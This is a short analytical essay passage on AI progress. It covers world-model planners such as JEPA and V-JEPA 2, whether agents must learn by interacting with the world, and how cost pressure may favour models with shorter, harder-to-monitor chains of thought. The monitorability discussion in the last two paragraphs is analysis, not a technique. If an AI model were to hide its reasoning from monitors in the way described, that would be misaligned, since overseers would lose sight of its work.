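Planners based on world models are at an earlier stage. In Seoul, LeCun said that AMI was developing world models with JEPA and that Korea could contribute its manufacturing strength and AI researchers, according to The Korea Times. These are plans for industrial AI, not results. Stronger evidence would be a planner that did well in factories or homes it had never seen and also beat a learned policy with the same training.

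AAAI's chapter on robotics gives a reason to expect slow progress. It argues that an agent can't learn to act by passively watching video, because it has to test its causal beliefs by interacting with the world. V-JEPA 2 partly fits this argument, since it needed recordings of robot movements as well as internet video. But it needed relatively few recordings, so agents may need little interaction.

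Limits on spending could also reduce the share of computation that goes to reasoning. In earlier research that Inc. Russia mentions, OpenAI found that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes less. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. A company that handles millions of requests has a reason to choose the model that writes less, even if its reasoning is harder to follow.

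A shorter chain of thought doesn't necessarily mean less planning. The model may write less because it has learned the answer, which moves the work into training, as Millidge expected. But it may instead be running its layers repeatedly, in which case it still does the work each time someone uses it. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know the computation per token as well as the number of tokens, and AI companies seldom publish both.
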